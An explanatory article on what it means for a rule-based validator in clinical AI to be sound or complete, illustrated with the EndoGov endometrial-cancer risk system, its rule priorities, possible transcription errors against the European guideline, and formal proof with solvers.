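# Validating a rule-based validator for clinical AI: soundness, completeness and missing evidence

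## What a rule-based validator does in a clinical AI system

A rule-based validator is a program that checks a proposed clinical decision against written rules before anyone acts on it. It receives the patient facts that other components have extracted and the decision that a model proposes, then accepts, flags or corrects that decision. The rules are the same for every case and usually come from a clinical guideline, a document in which medical societies set out how to classify and treat a disease.

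By the mid-1990s, before modern AI, researchers were writing executable medical rules in Arden Syntax, a notation made for the purpose, and running them on data that people had entered in structured form. Now image models and language models extract the rules' inputs from slides, genetic profiles and doctors' letters. Everything that produces the validator's inputs, from the laboratory test to the parsing of a report, is *upstream* of it.

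*EndoGov* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for endometrial cancer, or cancer of the womb lining. The system reads microscope images, molecular data and clinical records, and assigns each patient to a risk group. Its developers were worried about models that do well on average but break a guideline rule in the few patients the rule applies to. They trained three neural networks for comparison, which put 88% to 91% of patients in the right group but contradicted the guideline in 6.4% to 7.8% of the patients for whom an overriding rule applied. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, contradicted the guideline in 17.3% of those patients when used without a rule layer.

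### The disease and its guideline

After surgery for endometrial cancer, the main decision is how much further treatment to give, which depends on how likely the cancer is to return. *ESGO–ESTRO–ESP guidelines for the management of patients with endometrial carcinoma* (Concin, Matias-Guiu and colleagues, 2025), the current European guideline, defines risk groups by the estimated chance of recurrence within five years. Below 8% is low risk, and the guideline recommends no further treatment. From 8% to 14% is intermediate risk, and doctors should consider brachytherapy, radiation from a source placed inside the vagina. From 15% to 24% is high-intermediate risk, and patients should generally have external radiotherapy of the pelvis. A chance of 25% or more is high risk, and the usual recommendation is radiotherapy and chemotherapy together. The 2025 edition also has a category of uncertain risk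 for combinations of findings backed by too little data. EndoGov follows European guidelines from 2021 and 2022 and has only the four groups.

To place a patient, doctors look at the stage (how far the tumour has spread, from I to IV), the grade (how abnormal the cells look) and the tissue type. They also look at the molecular subtype, which describes what has gone wrong in the tumour's DNA. Kumari, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular Classification of Endometrial Carcinomas*, describe four subtypes:

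- **POLEmut**, about 7% of cases, has a mutation in the gene POLE and an excellent outlook.
- **MMRd**, about 28%, has lost the mismatch repair system, which corrects wrongly paired DNA letters. The outlook is intermediate.
- **p53abn** has an abnormal form of the protein p53. Most of these tumours are of the aggressive serous tissue type, and the outlook is poor.
- **NSMP**, "no specific molecular profile", has none of the three defects. It is the largest group, at about 40%, and its outlook varies with stage, grade and other features.

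A laboratory can detect MMRd and p53abn by staining a tissue sample. Detecting POLE mutations requires DNA sequencing, so the result is harder to get in hospitals that do not sequence routinely.

It is also the result that changes the most. The POLE gene encodes an enzyme that copies DNA, and one part of the enzyme corrects copying errors. When a mutation disables that part, errors accumulate until the tumour carries more than ten times as many mutations as even an MMRd tumour. These cancers can look dangerous under the microscope. Kumari and colleagues report that nearly half are high-grade. *Clinicopathological analysis of endometrial carcinomas harboring somatic POLE exonuclease domain mutations* reports that 60% were high-grade and 28% had areas that raised concern for serous carcinoma, yet no patient had a recurrence. The study's median follow-up of 33 months is shorter than the five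 years used to define the risk groups, but Kumari and colleagues report that 92% to 100% of patients with POLE-mutated tumours remain free of progression across studies. The immune system probably contributes, since the mutations produce many abnormal proteins for it to recognise, and immune cells often crowd these tumours.

A doctor who went by appearance alone would therefore give chemotherapy and radiation to a patient who needs neither. The European guidelines avoid this by ranking the findings. *New Pathological and Clinical Insights in Endometrial Cancer* reports that the earlier edition classes every POLEmut tumour up to stage II as low risk, whatever its grade, tissue type or spread into vessels. The 2025 edition keeps that stage limit and also covers tumours with several defects. Concin and colleagues classify a tumour with both a POLE mutation and abnormal p53 as POLEmut, and one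 with both MMRd and abnormal p53 as MMRd.

### How EndoGov divides the work

Dai and colleagues write their system as

D(x) = G(P(x), R)

where x is the raw material on one patient and D(x) is the risk group that comes out. P stands for three specialist agents that extract evidence, R for the set of rules, and G for the governance layer, which applies R to the output of P and contains the validator. An ordinary neural network would be D(x) = f(x), a single learned function with no point at which a rule could step in. Splitting the function also lets a tester examine the parts separately: P for whether it extracts the right facts, R for whether it matches the guideline, and G for whether it obeys R.

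The pathology agent uses a pretrained image model to convert the slide into a numerical description, which it compares with typical examples of each tissue type and grade. A language model then writes the closest matches into fixed fields. The clinical agent reads the tabular record and works out the stage. The molecular agent first looks for direct test results on POLE, mismatch repair and p53. If it finds none, it estimates the subtype from RNA levels, which show what genes are active, but this estimate is less reliable.

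The governance layer receives what is in effect a form with six entries: subtype, stage, tissue type, grade, invasion of the muscle wall of the womb, and invasion of lymph or blood vessels. These entries are the *surfaced evidence*, and G works only from them. The *patient state* is the set of facts that are true of the patient, whether or not anyone recorded or extracted them.

The molecular agent applies part of the guideline's ranking before the rules run. It checks for a POLE mutation, then MMRd, then p53abn, and reports the first it finds, or NSMP if it finds none. It therefore reports a tumour with both a POLE mutation and abnormal p53 as POLEmut, so no rule about p53 applies.

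The rule set R has 12 rules, which one of the authors transcribed from the guideline tables and a second researcher checked. Six of them give the idea:

| Rule | Priority | Trigger | Risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1_POLE | 1 | POLE mutation confirmed | Low |
| R2_P53 | 2 | p53abn, any stage | High |
| R2_P53_EX | 2 | p53abn, stage IA, no invasion of the muscle wall | High-intermediate |
| R3_MMRd_ADV | 3 | MMRd, stage II or above | High-intermediate |
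| R6_HISTO | 4 | Serous, clear-cell or undifferentiated tissue type | High |
| S1_NSMP_LO | 10 | NSMP, stage IA, endometrioid tissue type of grade 1 or 2 | Low |

A *trigger* is the fact or combination of facts that makes a rule apply. A rule is *active* when its trigger is present in the surfaced evidence. When several rules are active at once, their priority numbers determine which one takes precedence, with 1 the highest priority. If two rules share a number, as the two p53 rules do, a stored link marks one as an exception to the other.

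Rules with priorities 1 to 4 decide a case outright. Dai and colleagues call this the hard path. It applied to 279 of the 541 patients in their main dataset, including 166 under the general p53 rule and 49 under the POLE rule. For the other 262, who triggered none of these rules, the program looks up the combination of findings in a coded version of the guideline table. A language model reasons about the case only if the confidence of that lookup falls below a threshold.

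### One case from slide to label

Patient TCGA-AP-A051 has a POLE-mutated tumour that looks like a high-grade serous carcinoma. A conventional network that merges all the data predicts high risk for her, because the tissue's appearance and other high-risk signs outweigh one molecular result. EndoGov handles her case in four steps.

1. **Extraction.** The pathology agent reports a high-grade serous appearance and the molecular agent reports POLEmut. Both findings go onto the form, although they point in opposite directions.
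2. **Rule matching.** The program compares the form with the trigger of every rule and collects the rules that match. R1_POLE is one. As the table states it, the trigger of R6_HISTO is present too, since the tissue type is serous, though Dai and colleagues mention only the POLE rule in their account of the case.
3. **Choice of rule.** The program takes the matching rule with the lowest priority number and adopts its outcome. R1_POLE has priority 1 and R6_HISTO has priority 4, so the proposed label is low risk. The serous appearance does not shift the result at all, because nothing in this step averages the evidence.
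4. **Validation.** The validator works out the expected label again from the entries on the form and compares it with the proposal. Here both are low risk, and the label stands. Had the proposal been high risk, as the conventional network would have it, the validator would have replaced it with low risk and logged the reason.

The system records the matched rule, the path taken, the source of the molecular result and the validator's message. A clinician can check the decision against that record without knowing anything about the upstream models.

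The validator in step 4 starts from the same form as steps 2 and 3, so its agreement with the proposal shows that the label is consistent with the form, but not that the form describes the patient correctly. The number of interventions also doesn't measure how many mistakes the validator caught. It logged 261 interventions in the 541 patients, but Dai and colleagues explain that most were routine applications of an overriding rule, such as classifying p53abn as high risk, and that only 8 concerned inconsistencies among the patients without an overriding trigger.

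### What determinism provides

A validator is deterministic. Given the same form and proposal, it always returns the same verdict and names the rule that led to it. A doctor who disagrees can look up that rule, for example R1_POLE, then read and dispute the guideline clause it is based on. A hospital can rerun a case from last year under the same rules and get the same verdict.

Language models are at best nearly deterministic. Dai and colleagues ran theirs at temperature 0, the setting that suppresses random variation in the output, and call the result only "mostly deterministic", even though three repeated runs on 50 cases gave identical outputs. When they replaced GPT-4o with other models, overall accuracy fell from 94.3% to 88.2% with Llama-3.3-70B and 79.1% with Qwen2.5-72B, but the rate at which the system broke overriding rules did not change. Two p53abn patients got the wrong label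 under all three models, because a fixed step in the program wrongly applied the stage IA exception to them each time.

A rule-based validator also cannot correct false inputs. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how well rules perform and how much they depend on their inputs, using MedDEx, a treatment-planning system that runs guidelines as code. They gave a rule program and a language model identical facts about lung cancer patients, including the correct stage, and had each choose the treatment scenario that applied. The program agreed with the reference in 79.9% of cases, and the language model in 59.5% with the best of six prompting methods. They used small models, so the gap is weak evidence about the strongest ones now available. In a second experiment, they kept the rule program the same and degraded its inputs. The program chose the scenario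 found in the clinicians' own plans 67.0% of the time when it had structured facts and a calculated stage, but 24.7% of the time when it had a free-text profile and a stage guessed by the model.

The rules themselves can also be wrong. If the person transcribing a guideline writes "high" where the table has "low", the validator will impose "high" on every patient who meets the trigger, and the log will show no error. Even an accurate transcription leaves out part of the guideline. ESGO's *Management of Patients with Endometrial Carcinoma* (2026), the pocket edition of the European guideline, grades each recommendation from A (strongly recommended) to E (never recommended) and calls for clinicians to use their own judgement in individual circumstances. A rule made of a trigger, a priority and an outcome can't record the grade or allow for that judgement.

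### Validators and language models as judges

A second language model can also judge a model's decision. Unlike a rule-based validator, it can read free text and object to a decision for a reason that nobody wrote down as a rule. But its verdict may change with the wording of the prompt or the version of the model, and its explanation is also generated text, which may not reflect how it reached the verdict. Although a stronger model may well be a better judge than GPT-4o, it still would not provide a fixed rule that someone could inspect beforehand.

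The two methods can also share the work. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes PROVE, a system that checks the tables in clinical-trial reports. A language model interprets the row and column labels, and programmed validators check whether the numbers are consistent. In synthetic reports with planted errors, the validators found every error as long as the labels had the expected wording. When some labels were reworded, the validators found 52.7% of the errors using exact matches and 99.3% when a language model matched the labels. Their arithmetic was sound throughout, but exact matching had not always applied it to the right cells.

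A rule layer also governs only the decisions its rules cover. When Dai and colleagues added their rule layer to GPT-4o, violations of the overriding rules fell to zero, but only 52.9% of patients were placed in the right risk group. Any claim about a validator's reliability is therefore hard to interpret without knowing exactly what the validator covers. For EndoGov, the claim rests partly on 26 cases written to provoke failures. The validator intercepted all 26, but its developers cautioned that it cannot catch everything when upstream evidence is missing.

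## What soundness and completeness mean for a validator

Dai and colleagues describe this limit by calling the validator sound, because "any non-compliant decision against an active rule is flagged", but not complete. Both terms come from logic, and computer scientists have since given them several meanings, some of which contradict each other. A reader who knows another meaning can easily misread the claim.

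### Definitions

The definitions need five symbols:

- w is the patient state.
- X = P(w) is the surfaced evidence, or "the form" for short. P here stands for everything upstream, whereas in EndoGov's own formula it stands only for the extraction agents.
- y is the proposed decision, such as a risk group.
- R is the rule set.
- V(X, y) is the verdict, either "accept" or "flag". A correction counts as a flag, since the validator has to detect a conflict before it can correct it.

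A label breaks the rules if it contradicts the active rule that takes precedence. For the patient with a POLE mutation and a serous-looking tumour, R1_POLE requires low risk and R6_HISTO requires high risk, so any label contradicts at least one active rule. If contradicting any active rule counted as a violation, a sound validator would have to flag even the correct label. Let B(s, y) mean that, given the facts s, the rule in R that takes precedence requires a label other than y. If no rule applies, B(s, y) is false. The facts s can be those on the form or those true of the patient.

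With ⇒ for "implies", the three guarantees are:

- Soundness: for all X and y, B(X, y) ⇒ V(X, y) = flag.
- Completeness: for all w and y, B(w, y) ⇒ V(P(w), y) = flag.
- Freedom from false alarms: for all w and y, V(P(w), y) = flag ⇒ B(w, y).

Soundness and completeness both mean that the validator misses no violations. The only difference is that soundness counts as violations the decisions that break a rule given the facts on the form, while completeness uses the facts about the patient.

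Suppose a patient has an endometrioid tumour at stage IB and the model proposes intermediate risk. Under EndoGov's rules that is correct if the subtype is NSMP, but a p53abn tumour at the same stage is high risk. If EndoGov's validator works as designed, it would give these results:

| True subtype | Subtype on the form | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p53abn | p53abn | Flag | Violation caught |
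| p53abn | NSMP | Accept | Violation missed |
| NSMP | p53abn | Flag | False alarm |
| NSMP | NSMP | Accept | Correct decision accepted |

The validator behaves soundly in every row because each verdict is correct given the data on the form. It is incomplete because it accepts a classification of intermediate risk for a patient whose tumour is p53abn but whose form lists NSMP.

If the form wrongly lists p53abn for an NSMP patient, a sound validator must raise a false alarm, because the proposed label is right for the patient but breaks a rule when checked against the form. EndoGov's validator would then replace the label and move her from intermediate to high risk. Dai and colleagues warn that a false p53abn result in a low-risk NSMP patient would lead to overtreatment. No validator can be both sound and free from false alarms if upstream components can make this kind of error.

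Some upstream errors do no harm. If the pathology agent records a serous tumour as clear-cell, for example, the same rule applies and requires the same label. Completeness therefore requires only that errors in the form never hide a violation.

### Three extreme validators

A validator that flags every decision is sound, and it is also complete however much evidence is missing, because it never lets a violation through. It would have intercepted all 26 of EndoGov's constructed cases. But it raises a false alarm on every correct decision, so a clinician would have to review every patient and the validator would save no work. People who say that missing evidence makes completeness impossible are assuming that the validator must accept at least some decisions.

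A validator that flags nothing never raises a false alarm, but it is neither sound nor complete if R contains at least one rule that a proposed label could break.

If R is empty, B(s, y) is false for every set of facts and every label, because there is no rule to break. Every validator is then sound and complete, including the one that flags nothing. That validator behaves the same way with EndoGov's 12 rules but fails both tests there. Developers could make an unsound validator sound by deleting the rules it fails to enforce.

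| Validator | Sound | Complete | Free from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flags nothing, with rules that a label could break | No | No | Yes |
| Flags nothing, with an empty rule set | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the label with the form correctly | Yes | Only if upstream errors never hide a violation | Only if upstream errors never create an apparent one |

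Soundness therefore doesn't show how much of a guideline the rules cover. EndoGov's rules have a gap in coverage. When no other rule matches, its last rule, S5_DEFAULT, leaves the decision to a language model's reasoning. Because S5_DEFAULT prescribes no label, the language model cannot break it, and the validator has nothing specific to enforce.

### Competing meanings of the two words

In logic, a proof system is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. The computer scientist Yannis Smaragdakis likewise calls a program analysis sound if every claim it produces about a program is true.

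The errors this definition rules out depend on the kind of claim being made. One of Smaragdakis's examples is an analysis that reports races, which are faults where parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other's data. If the analysis is sound, every race it reports is real, so there are no false alarms. Another example is an analysis that declares a program free of type errors, such as multiplying a number by a name. If that analysis is sound, no type error can occur when the program runs, so it has missed none.

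The blog post *A sound bug finder is an unsound correctness prover* (2014) applies this to a single tool. A bug finder that misses some bugs is still sound if every bug it reports is real. The same tool is unsound when its users treat the absence of a report as proof that the program is correct.

A validator's "flag" means that the decision breaks a rule, and its "accept" means that it doesn't. The definition of soundness used here concerns acceptance. Its contrapositive is that if V(X, y) = accept, then y breaks no rule on the form. This matches the meaning of soundness in logic, as long as everyone understands "accept" as a claim about the form.

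Specialists in static verification, which checks a program without running it, mostly call an analysis "sound" if it misses no faults. Teaching slides from the University of Washington define soundness as no false negatives and completeness as no false positives. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto by Livshits and colleagues, explains why the two are hard to combine. A sound analysis has to cover everything a program could do. To keep the task manageable, it also covers behaviour that never occurs, which can produce false alarms.

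In dynamic analysis, which observes a program as it runs, "sound" often has the reverse meaning. Smaragdakis notes in the abstract of a 2016 talk at the programming conference SPLASH that a sound dynamic analysis typically warns only of real bugs, whereas a sound static analysis catches all real bugs.

The field closest to validators is runtime monitoring, in which one program watches another and reports whether the second meets a specification. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) call a monitor sound if it rejects only runs that break the specification and accepts only runs that meet it, and violation-complete if it rejects every run that breaks the specification. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) still use the terms this way in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*. What Dai and colleagues call soundness is therefore closer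 to violation-completeness, judged on the form.

Under the monitoring definition, a monitor that never gives a verdict is sound because it is never wrong. A validator that flags nothing would also be sound if the absence of a flag meant "no opinion". But in a clinical system an unflagged decision goes through, so the absence of a flag has to count as acceptance.

A monitor's verdict can also depend on evidence that has not yet arrived. Amara and colleagues give the example of a requirement that every request is eventually followed by a grant. A monitor can never establish a violation, because the grant may still come, or compliance, because another request may follow. Aceto and colleagues prove more generally that, if a run may stop at any point, a monitor that cannot withdraw a verdict can be both sound and fully complete only when the specification allows all runs or none. The empty run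 already meets or breaks the specification, so a fully complete monitor must give its verdict before anything has happened, and that verdict must be right for every possible continuation. A clinical validator has an advantage because a hospital can run it again when a new test result arrives.

*Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) defines soundness and completeness relative to the evidence received, for monitors whose messages may arrive late or not at all. A sound and complete monitor gives a verdict as soon as every possible extension of its current knowledge leads to the same answer, and does not have to decide before then. EndoGov's guarantee is also relative to the evidence received, but it is less cautious because the validator treats the subtype on the form as a fact, even if the molecular agent inferred it from RNA and another subtype is possible.

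*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer* (2026), which tests methods for checking clinical rule sets on 832 synthetic examples, uses the terms in another way. It calls a definite but wrong verdict unsound, whether the verdict misses a violation or raises a false alarm. When describing its own verifier, it uses "complete" only for a procedure that always reaches a definite verdict and never returns "unknown".

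| Usage | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Static verification | No missed violations | No false alarms |
| Bug-finding and runtime monitoring | Every reported violation is real | No missed violations |
| *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer* | No definite verdict is wrong | Every verdict is definite |
| Dai and colleagues | No missed violations, judged on the form | No missed violations, judged on the patient |

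### How to read EndoGov's claim

EndoGov's validator misses any violation that an upstream error has hidden, and it raises a false flag when given a false p53abn result. Calling it "sound but incomplete" would therefore mislead readers. Someone trained in static verification would think it catches every violation and sometimes raises a false alarm, which is a dangerous misreading because it can miss violations. Someone who works on runtime monitoring would expect it to miss some violations but would wrongly trust every flag.

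In static verification terms, the validator is sound relative to X and unsound relative to w. For clinicians, this means it should flag every decision that breaks a rule on the evidence it receives, but can miss violations when that evidence is incomplete or wrong. Dai and colleagues mention only missing evidence when they disclaim completeness, but elsewhere they acknowledge that the validator cannot repair incorrect extraction either. They describe their guarantee as conditional, holding only once the upstream agents have put the relevant trigger on the form.

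Program analysis has a similar gap between the guarantee and its usual description. Smaragdakis points out that an analysis that is sound for a simplified version of a programming language is typically unsound for the full language. *In Defense of Soundiness*, by Livshits and colleagues, uses "soundiness" for being sound except in a few known respects. It reports that every practical tool for analysing whole programs is unsound if it is reasonably precise and scalable, and that most researchers outside a small group of experts don't know this. A developer who calls a validator sound should therefore say in the same sentence which facts it is sound against.

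Even with that qualification, EndoGov's results contain an apparent counterexample in the two p53abn patients to whom the program wrongly applied the stage IA exception. Dai and colleagues attribute the error to the rule-mapping step. If they are right, p53abn was on the form, and the validator accepted a label that broke the general p53 rule, which should have taken precedence. The validator probably repeated the mistake when it worked out the expected label, so the two wrong answers agreed.

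Soundness is a claim about every possible form and every possible label, so a single failure would refute it, but tests of 26 combinations cannot establish it. Dai and colleagues also write that intercepting the 26 constructed cases confirms soundness, but that result can only support it.

### What soundness depends on

The program must match every rule whose trigger is on the form. It can miss a rule because of differences in wording, for instance if the rule looks for "p53abn" and the form contains "abnormal p53". EndoGov reduces this risk by converting p53 abnormalities to one standard term before the rules run.

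Checking this premise requires a definition of "active" that doesn't depend on the program. Dai and colleagues say in one passage that the validator works out the expected label from the form, and in another that it receives the proposed label and a list of the rules that have already matched. If it relies on that list, it cannot enforce a rule that the matching step missed. If "active" means "on the list", the missed rule was never active, so the validator is sound by definition. The claim is informative only if a person or a separate program identifies the active rules by comparing the form with the written triggers.

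When several active rules conflict, the program must also choose the right one. EndoGov uses priority numbers, a stored link between the two p53 rules, and a fallback that selects the higher-risk group when conflicting rules have equal priority. The program has to check the link before it uses the fallback. Otherwise the fallback would always choose "high" over "high-intermediate", and the exception would never take effect.

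EndoGov's published figures suggest that the program does not always follow its published priorities. R3_MMRd_ADV (priority 3) assigns high-intermediate risk to MMRd tumours at stage II or above. It outranks R5_ADV (priority 4), which assigns high risk to any tumour at stage III or above, so an MMRd tumour at stage III should be high-intermediate. But R3_MMRd_ADV is missing from Dai and colleagues' list of the rules that decided the 279 hard-path cases. Of the 147 MMRd patients, 119 went to the table lookup, which leaves about 28 on the hard path. The tissue-type rule decided only five cases in total, so the rules for stage III and above probably decided most of the 28, although R3_MMRd_ADV should have outranked them. High risk may well be the better label for these patients, but anyone who tested the program against the published priorities would find violations that the validator did not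 flag.

Another premise is that the validator returns a verdict for every input. A form may have an empty entry or a stage written in a format that the validator cannot read. If the validator crashes or runs out of time and the decision goes through anyway, the validator has in effect accepted it. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer* describes a verifier that had a similar error. The verifier uses a solver, a program that either finds an input that breaks a required property or proves that none exists. For a time, it reported that the property held whenever the solver timed out. The developers found the error during their evaluation and fixed it, so a timeout now produces "unknown".

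Finally, the formal definition ends with the validator's verdict, but a flag protects the patient only if someone or something acts on it. A busy clinician may dismiss a warning, leaving the wrong label in place even though the validator was sound. EndoGov avoids this by correcting the label automatically, but a false alarm then replaces a correct label with a wrong one, which stays unless a clinician notices the change in the log.

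Developers can check the first three premises exhaustively if the form is small enough. If each of the six entries on EndoGov's form had no more than ten possible values, including "missing", there would be at most a million forms, or four million combinations of a form and a proposed label. A computer could run the validator on all of them and compare its verdicts with those of a second program that someone else wrote from the same rules. The second program has to be independent because otherwise both might contain the same error, as probably happened with the stage IA exception.

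*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer* uses exhaustive checks of this kind. It establishes the right answers for its decision rules by running through every possible input without using the solver being tested. It also codes a published guideline on infants with fever and proves that the rules meet a stated safety requirement for all 1,696 combinations of age and test results.

The same method cannot establish completeness, because a list of every possible form does not show which patients would produce each one. It also uses the rules as written, including any transcription errors.

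## Errors in the rules that a validator cannot see

If a clinician trusts a label to be right for the patient because a validator accepted it, they are assuming three things: that the program executes its rules correctly, that the rules state the guideline correctly, and that following the guideline is right for this patient. Soundness covers only the first. The rules may still misstate the guideline, and even a faithful rule can lead to the wrong treatment for a patient whose circumstances the guideline does not account for. These errors can occur even when every entry on the form is complete and correct.

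### A fault that the program and its checker shared

EndoGov wrongly applied the exception for stage IA tumours without muscle invasion to two p53abn patients, and its validator did not catch the error. Dai and colleagues call this a "rule-boundary error" in the deterministic mapping, the fixed code that turns the form's entries into a risk group. They do not say which condition of the exception the patients failed to meet. Treating an empty entry for muscle invasion as "no invasion" could cause such a mistake.

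The fault is probably in the code for the guideline table. In control experiments, Dai and colleagues ran the coded table without a language model and found the same rate of violations. They found no violations when they used the overriding rules without the table, either combined with a simple statistical model or applied to GPT-4o's answers.

The published counts do not reveal the error. They list 166 decisions under the general p53 rule and none under the exception. The dataset has 158 patients with p53abn tumours, and the molecular agent wrongly labelled another 8 as p53abn, for a total of 166. The general rule's count therefore seems to include all of these patients, even the two who received the exception's label. Either the count merges the two rules, or the exception took effect after the program had recorded which rule applied.

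The validator probably missed the error because it used the same mapping that produced the label. Let m(X) be the label that the mapping gives for form X, so the proposed label is y = m(X). If the validator also uses m to work out the expected label, it flags the decision only when y ≠ m(X), which cannot happen here, whatever m contains. If a programmer changed m to put every patient at low risk, the validator would accept all of those labels. It could still catch a wrong label from another source, such as a language model. Dai and colleagues do not say outright that the two steps share code, but the validator's acceptance of both labels fits that explanation.

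A validator with its own mapping, g, would flag any case where g(X) ≠ m(X). It would miss an error only where both mappings gave the same wrong label. The programmer who writes g should work from the guideline rather than the 12 compiled rules, because otherwise g will contain any mistakes made in compiling them.

### How the compiled rules compare with the guideline

Dai and colleagues compiled their rules from the 2021 ESGO–ESTRO–ESP risk table and a 2022 guideline from the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO). *Impact of Coexisting Adenomyosis on the Histopathological, Immunohistochemical, and Molecular Features*, a study of patients at one hospital, restates the 2021 table by stage and subtype. Several of EndoGov's published rules differ from that restatement:

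| Tumour | EndoGov's published rules | 2021 table, as restated |
|---|---|---|
| POLEmut, stage I–II | Low | Low |
| POLEmut, stage IVB | Low | Advanced or metastatic |
| p53abn, stage IA, no muscle invasion | High-intermediate | Intermediate |
| p53abn, stage I–IVA, with muscle invasion | High | High |
| MMRd, stage IA, low-grade endometrioid, little or no vessel invasion | Intermediate | Low |
| MMRd, stage II | High-intermediate | High-intermediate |
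| MMRd, stage III–IVA, no tumour left after surgery | High-intermediate | High |

The clearest difference between EndoGov's rules and the guideline is in R1_POLE, which applies to any confirmed POLE mutation, regardless of stage. The guideline's POLE criterion stops at stage II in both the 2021 and 2025 editions. *Current Approaches to the Management of Patients with Endometrial Cancer* reports that the 2021 guideline classes every stage IVB tumour as advanced or metastatic, whatever its subtype. EndoGov has a rule that assigns stage IVB tumours to high risk, but R1_POLE overrides it because it has priority 1 and the stage IVB rule has priority 4. A patient with a POLE mutation and distant spread would therefore be classed as low risk, the group for which the guideline recommends no further treatment.

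It is unclear whether this affected anyone in the study. R1_POLE decided 49 cases, which matches the 48 patients with POLE-mutated tumours plus one whom the molecular agent mislabelled. So the program apparently excluded nobody because of stage, but Dai and colleagues do not report these patients' stages. POLE-mutated tumours have such a good outlook that low risk may prove right for some patients at stage III, but the guideline does not classify them as low risk, and EndoGov is supposed to follow the guideline.

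The p53 exception assigns a higher risk group than the restated table does, which would mean external radiotherapy instead of brachytherapy. The ESMO guideline is unlikely to explain the difference, since Dai and colleagues attribute the exception to the ESGO clause. A restatement can contain mistakes too, so a developer should check the original table before changing the rule.

For stage III MMRd tumours, two errors may cancel out. The published rules and priorities give high-intermediate risk, but judging by EndoGov's case counts, the program appears to assign high risk, as the restated table does. A tester would find a fault when comparing the program with its published rules, but not when comparing it with the guideline.

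The rules for early MMRd tumours also conflict. S3_MMRd_INT assigns intermediate risk at stage IA or IB. S4_MMRd_HI assigns high-intermediate risk when the tumour has deeply invaded the muscle wall, the feature that distinguishes stage IB from IA. Both rules have priority 10, and EndoGov resolves ties in favour of the higher-risk group. If the program follows its published rules, S3_MMRd_INT can therefore never decide a stage IB case.

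High accuracy doesn't rule out errors of this kind, because whoever assigns the reference labels also has to interpret the guideline. Dai and colleagues describe patient TCGA-AX-A05Z, who has a grade 2 NSMP tumour at stage IB without vessel invasion. They count EndoGov's label of high-intermediate risk as correct and a conventional network's label of intermediate risk as a mistake. But if the tumour is endometrioid, both the restated table and EndoGov's rule for NSMP tumours at stage IB give intermediate risk, so the network may have been right. For their second dataset, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the reference labels come from the same guideline tables as the rules.

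Expert review can catch an error in a rule only if the experts see the rule itself or a case that exposes the error. Three gynaecological oncologists reviewed 20 of EndoGov's outputs and gave the override mechanism full marks for trustworthiness in POLE and p53abn cases. They could have noticed the missing stage limit only if the sample included a POLE-mutated tumour at stage III or IV. Dai and colleagues plan to check the rules more directly by having three oncologists compare each one with the guideline.

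### What a formal proof adds

A formal proof can show that a set of rules has a stated property for every possible input. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer* compares formal proof with testing on a sample of inputs. Of its 832 rule sets, 612 violated a safety property. Tests with 1,000 random inputs per rule set found violations in 569 of these and wrongly reported the other 43 as safe. The solver-based verifier found all 612, taking an average of three milliseconds per rule set.

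Random tests found every violation that required up to four conditions or successive visits to coincide, but only 56.5% of those that required six and 35.7% of those that required twelve. A fault that appears only when twelve yes/no conditions all hold affects one combination in 2¹² = 4,096, so the chance that 1,000 random inputs all miss it is (1 − 1/4,096)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 78%. A panel of three physicians showed a similar pattern, finding 16 of 20 violations in a smaller set but only one of the four that required six conditions.

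GPT-5.5, used as a judge, also found all 612 violations, so the proofs did not detect more. Their advantage is that when the solver finds no violation, it has ruled one out for every input, whereas a language model may have missed one. That guarantee assumes that the solver and the translation of the rules are correct.

Someone still has to state the property to be proved. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer* tested the method on three real guidelines by coding them, proving that each coded version met a safety property, and then introducing a transcription error into each. In the guideline on infants with fever, the rule lost its criterion for a high neutrophil count, a sign of infection. The solver returned the case of a 22-day-old with a high count whom the faulty rule would send home. In a guideline on severe high blood pressure in pregnancy, the rule used "and" instead of "or",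 so a woman with only one of the two pressure readings in the severe range would go untreated. In a stroke guideline, the rule lost one of its blood-pressure limits and would recommend a clot-dissolving drug for a patient for whom it was unsafe.

The solver found these errors because the safety property still contained the condition missing from the rule. If one person had left the neutrophil count out of both, the proof would have succeeded. Similarly, if a solver checked EndoGov against the property "no patient at stage III or IV is low risk", it would quickly return a patient with a POLE mutation as a counterexample. But a developer who believed that the POLE rule had no stage limit would not write that property, or would add an exception for POLE. Someone else should therefore write the properties directly from the guideline.

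*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines formal proof with clinical rules to check chatbot replies in mental-health conversations. The research team drafted four rules from published guidelines, and two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised them. One rule requires a reply to a person in crisis to include 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers. Another forbids giving a dose for any medicine the reply names. The rules rely on 16 facts about the message and the reply, such as whether the user mentions a lethal means of self-harm.

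Lyu and colleagues used the Z3 solver to prove seven properties of these rules. One is that the crisis check fires exactly when the reply contains neither number and the user is in crisis or talking about self-harm. Another is that a conversation about disordered eating triggers the check only if there are also signs of crisis.

They then ran the rules on every valid combination of facts. Eleven independent yes/no facts give 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations. Two linked yes/no facts allow 3 combinations, two four-level grades allow 16, and the type of conversation has 4 values. The total is 2,048 × 3 × 16 × 4 = 393,216. This confirmed that every check can fire, that each combination leads to exactly one outcome, and that a reply passes only when no check fires.

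Several of the seven properties mostly restate the rules, so their main use is to catch mistakes when someone revises the rules. The solver can recheck each revision within seconds, but it cannot determine which revision clinicians should make. In a pilot, the two clinicians agreed least about the crisis check, with a kappa of 0.513, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement expected by chance. One reason was that the rule did not specify whether "harm to self" included self-injury without suicidal intent. One clinician decided that it did, but the solver could have proved the opposite rule just as consistent. Adding this kind of self-injury to the rule changed the outcome in 42 of 294 test conversations.

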